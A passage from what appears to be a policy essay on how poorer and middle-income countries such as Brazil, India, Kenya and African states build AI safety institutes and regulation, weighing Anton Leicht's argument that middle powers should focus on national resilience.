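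Leaving out the compute threshold therefore looks sensible for Peru and Chile, and defensible for Brazil. Leaving out catastrophic risk altogether is harder to justify. Even a government with no power over AI developers can decide who takes charge if an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down its hospitals. It could also ask companies that have filed safety reports in Brussels or California for copies. This would take little effort, and officials would learn something about the supplier even from a refusal. Brazil's bill includes reporting of serious incidents, which is a start, but officials would learn of most incidents only after the harm had begun.

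### Institutes in countries without frontier developers

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) lists the AI safety institutes set up after the British AI safety summit of 2023. They are in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, all of them high-income. Some have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. A poorer country that wants its own institute has to decide what the institute would do, since the country may have no frontier AI developer to visit and little computing power for tests.

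India announced its institute in January 2025. The government chose a "hub and spoke" arrangement over one central laboratory, so a small coordinating body works with universities and other research institutions. This suits India, which has many good engineering colleges. In November 2025 the government published guidelines that relied on existing laws, having concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law. India has therefore taken the effective altruism hubs' advice on institutes but not on regulation.

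Kenya instead joined an international network. In November 2024 it became one of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its work better, because members compare methods and run joint tests but don't make rules for companies. In mid-2026 Kenya was still the only member from a low- or middle-income country.

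Membership in the network of AI safety institutes is a poor measure of what a government can do at home. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute or office anywhere in Africa in 2025, so by their count Kenya had joined the network before it had an institute. India had announced an institute but wasn't in the network.

Membership has still been useful to Kenya, because without it the other members might not have included Swahili in a joint test in 2025. But a Kenyan official who wanted to test a hospital's chatbot next month would need staff and equipment, which membership doesn't provide.

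In Brazil, the think tanks CEBRI and ITS Rio have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. They designed it for a country that uses frontier models but doesn't make them, and it would give technical advice rather than regulate. The word "opportunities" could help win over ministries that regard safety as a luxury, but it could also give the institute a reason to spend most of its time promoting AI. The proposal has no budget or legal mandate yet. The Brazilian government separately announced an institute focused on environmental uses at the Paris AI summit in 2025. No Latin American government had an AI safety institute operating by mid-2026.

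PL 2338 does not create a government institute. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains that under Brazil's constitution, only the executive can propose new administrative structures. The executive therefore sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 to create a national system for AI development, regulation and governance. Advocates who spent 2025 asking deputies to write an institute into PL 2338 would have been asking people who had no power to propose one.

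### Plans for a shared African body

Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. That must be 11 of 41 states, because Africa has 54 countries and no other fraction gives this percentage. "Any concrete activity" is a low bar, so the figure doesn't show that those 11 countries protect their people well, and it doesn't cover the countries that nobody measured. Segun and colleagues also define safety broadly, to include threats to people's security and to the environment, so the number working on loss of control is probably smaller.

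They propose an African AI safety institute, an annual forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. They also want governments to educate the public about AI and to put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first. The early-warning system is needed because a government that has to wait for an American company to report an influence campaign may not hear about it until after the vote. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election.

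A shared institute makes sense because few African countries could staff one alone, as Liz Orembo has also argued. But its members would have to agree on which languages and risks to test first, and some of the governments paying for it might be using AI to watch their opponents. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Many of those proposing the institute work at research organisations that could expect a role in it. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a funder should ask for a plan that explains who would appoint the director.

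Researchers can work together across countries without waiting for their governments to agree. The Global South AI Safety Research Network launched in February 2026, the month of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, to work across poorer regions. A research network can help a team in Nairobi reuse a test from São Paulo, which may be quicker than asking two foreign ministries to cooperate. But it can't require a company to hand over a model or a hospital to stop using one.

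### China has the developers

China is also a middle-income country, but unlike Brazil's and Kenya's governments, its government has jurisdiction over frontier developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules from the internet regulator, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. If the regulator objects, a Chinese company can't move its headquarters abroad as easily as a foreign supplier can leave Peru.

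Several Chinese universities, laboratories and state research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. An official Chinese framework on AI risks discusses loss of human control. China isn't a member of the international network, which is another sign that membership is a poor measure of capacity.

Income can't explain this difference. Argentina is slightly richer per person than China but has no frontier AI developer to regulate, so the advice to influence a government with power over AI companies suits China much better than Argentina.

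Other parts of the hubs' advice fit China worse. The government tightly controls independent advocacy, and since 2017 foreign non-profits have needed a Chinese sponsor and police registration to open an office. The regulator's assessments also check for political content, so a model can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Someone in Beijing who wanted to reduce the risk of losing control of AI might achieve more by doing research at a state institute than by founding a campaign group.

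Even governments with as much leverage as those of the United States and China may choose not to use it together. Presidents Trump and Xi set AI regulation aside at their meeting in late September 2026, according to Senado Notícias. A statement from Brazil or Kenya probably could not have changed that on its own.

### National interests or global governance

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates outside the United States and China put too much effort into influencing how those two countries develop AI. They push for laws that would bind foreign companies, lobby for treaties, and look for ways to put pressure on Washington. He thinks they should help their own countries cope with AI instead.

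He expects the EU to struggle to enforce any rule that becomes a real burden, because American companies can ask their government for help. Such rules worked best when officials could draft them quietly, and AI now gets too much attention for that. He also thinks the United Nations has no real power over an issue when a major state objects.

He argues that these campaigns backfire politically. American opponents can present AI safety as a foreign attempt to control their economy. At home, governments come to distrust advisers who want to use the country's limited bargaining power for a benefit to the whole world. In a movement with few staff, each person who works on a treaty is also unavailable for other work.

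Leicht wants advocates to work on defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and on what happens when income moves from local workers to American AI companies. The United States could tax those companies and share out the money, but most other countries couldn't. He also thinks advocates should help governments write national AI strategies, even if this makes those governments less interested in safety regulation for a while.

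Most of his evidence comes from Europe. If the EU can't bind American developers for long, Peru is even less likely to, so his doubts about leverage apply more strongly to LMICs. Those doubts also support leaving compute thresholds out of the Latin American laws. He is less convincing when he treats pressure on companies as close to hopeless. Meta's concession in Brazil suggests that a government can win concessions on a narrow issue that matters to its own citizens, which is the kind of national interest he favours.

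One objection, in a reply from Nigeria, is that his picture assumes state capacity that many countries lack. To defend hospitals and banks against AI-assisted attacks, a government needs investigators, secure computers and funding that continues after the next election. To make up for lost wages, it needs a tax system that reaches most of the economy and a way to pay people who work informally. The French government can debate which of these to build first. In a country where no agency has yet done anything concrete about AI safety, the government may be unable to act on an adviser's recommendation of "resilience".

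The objection is good, but it doesn't justify the strategy that Leicht criticises, because a state too weak to run its own defences usually has little bargaining power in Washington either. The objection better supports building basic capacity first, such as a trained incident response team, and sharing the expensive parts with neighbours. An African institute could serve national interests this way even if it never influenced an American developer.

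Leicht's advice also carries the risk that a ministry may respond by asking for more data centres and fewer rules, much as Araujo feared in Brazil. Leicht mostly accepts this risk as worth taking. Such a response could help the country's economy even if the safety advocate achieves less than she expected.

### Whether newcomers should approach ministries

Some writers say a single good submission can sway a ministry. Others advise newcomers to stay away from policymakers, and Araujo gave similar advice to groups without a track record. Both sides rely mainly on experience, and both could be right about different ministries.

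The hopeful view is most plausible where few people reply to a consultation and nobody in the ministry knows the subject. An official with a week to finish a draft may welcome two clear paragraphs she can paste in. In Brazil, by contrast, Congress held about a dozen public hearings on the AI bill, and unions, industry and artists all campaigned over the text. Data Privacy Brasil, an established organisation with lawyers, publicly objected to the weakening of the bill, but the senator still removed the worker protections. A first submission from a student group would have had little chance of changing his mind.

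A written reply to a public consultation carries a small risk, because officials expect the quality to vary and will ignore a weak one. A private meeting with a minister is riskier, because if it goes badly, the group will find it harder to get another. A new group could start with written replies on narrow points, such as how a bill defines a serious incident, and ask an experienced local lawyer to read each one before the group submits it.

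The group could also check whether its submissions influence the law by saving the draft from before the consultation, comparing it with the next version, and looking for changes that only it had proposed. Copied wording would be better evidence than a friendly email from the ministry, though an official might have already planned the change or taken the same phrase from the European law.
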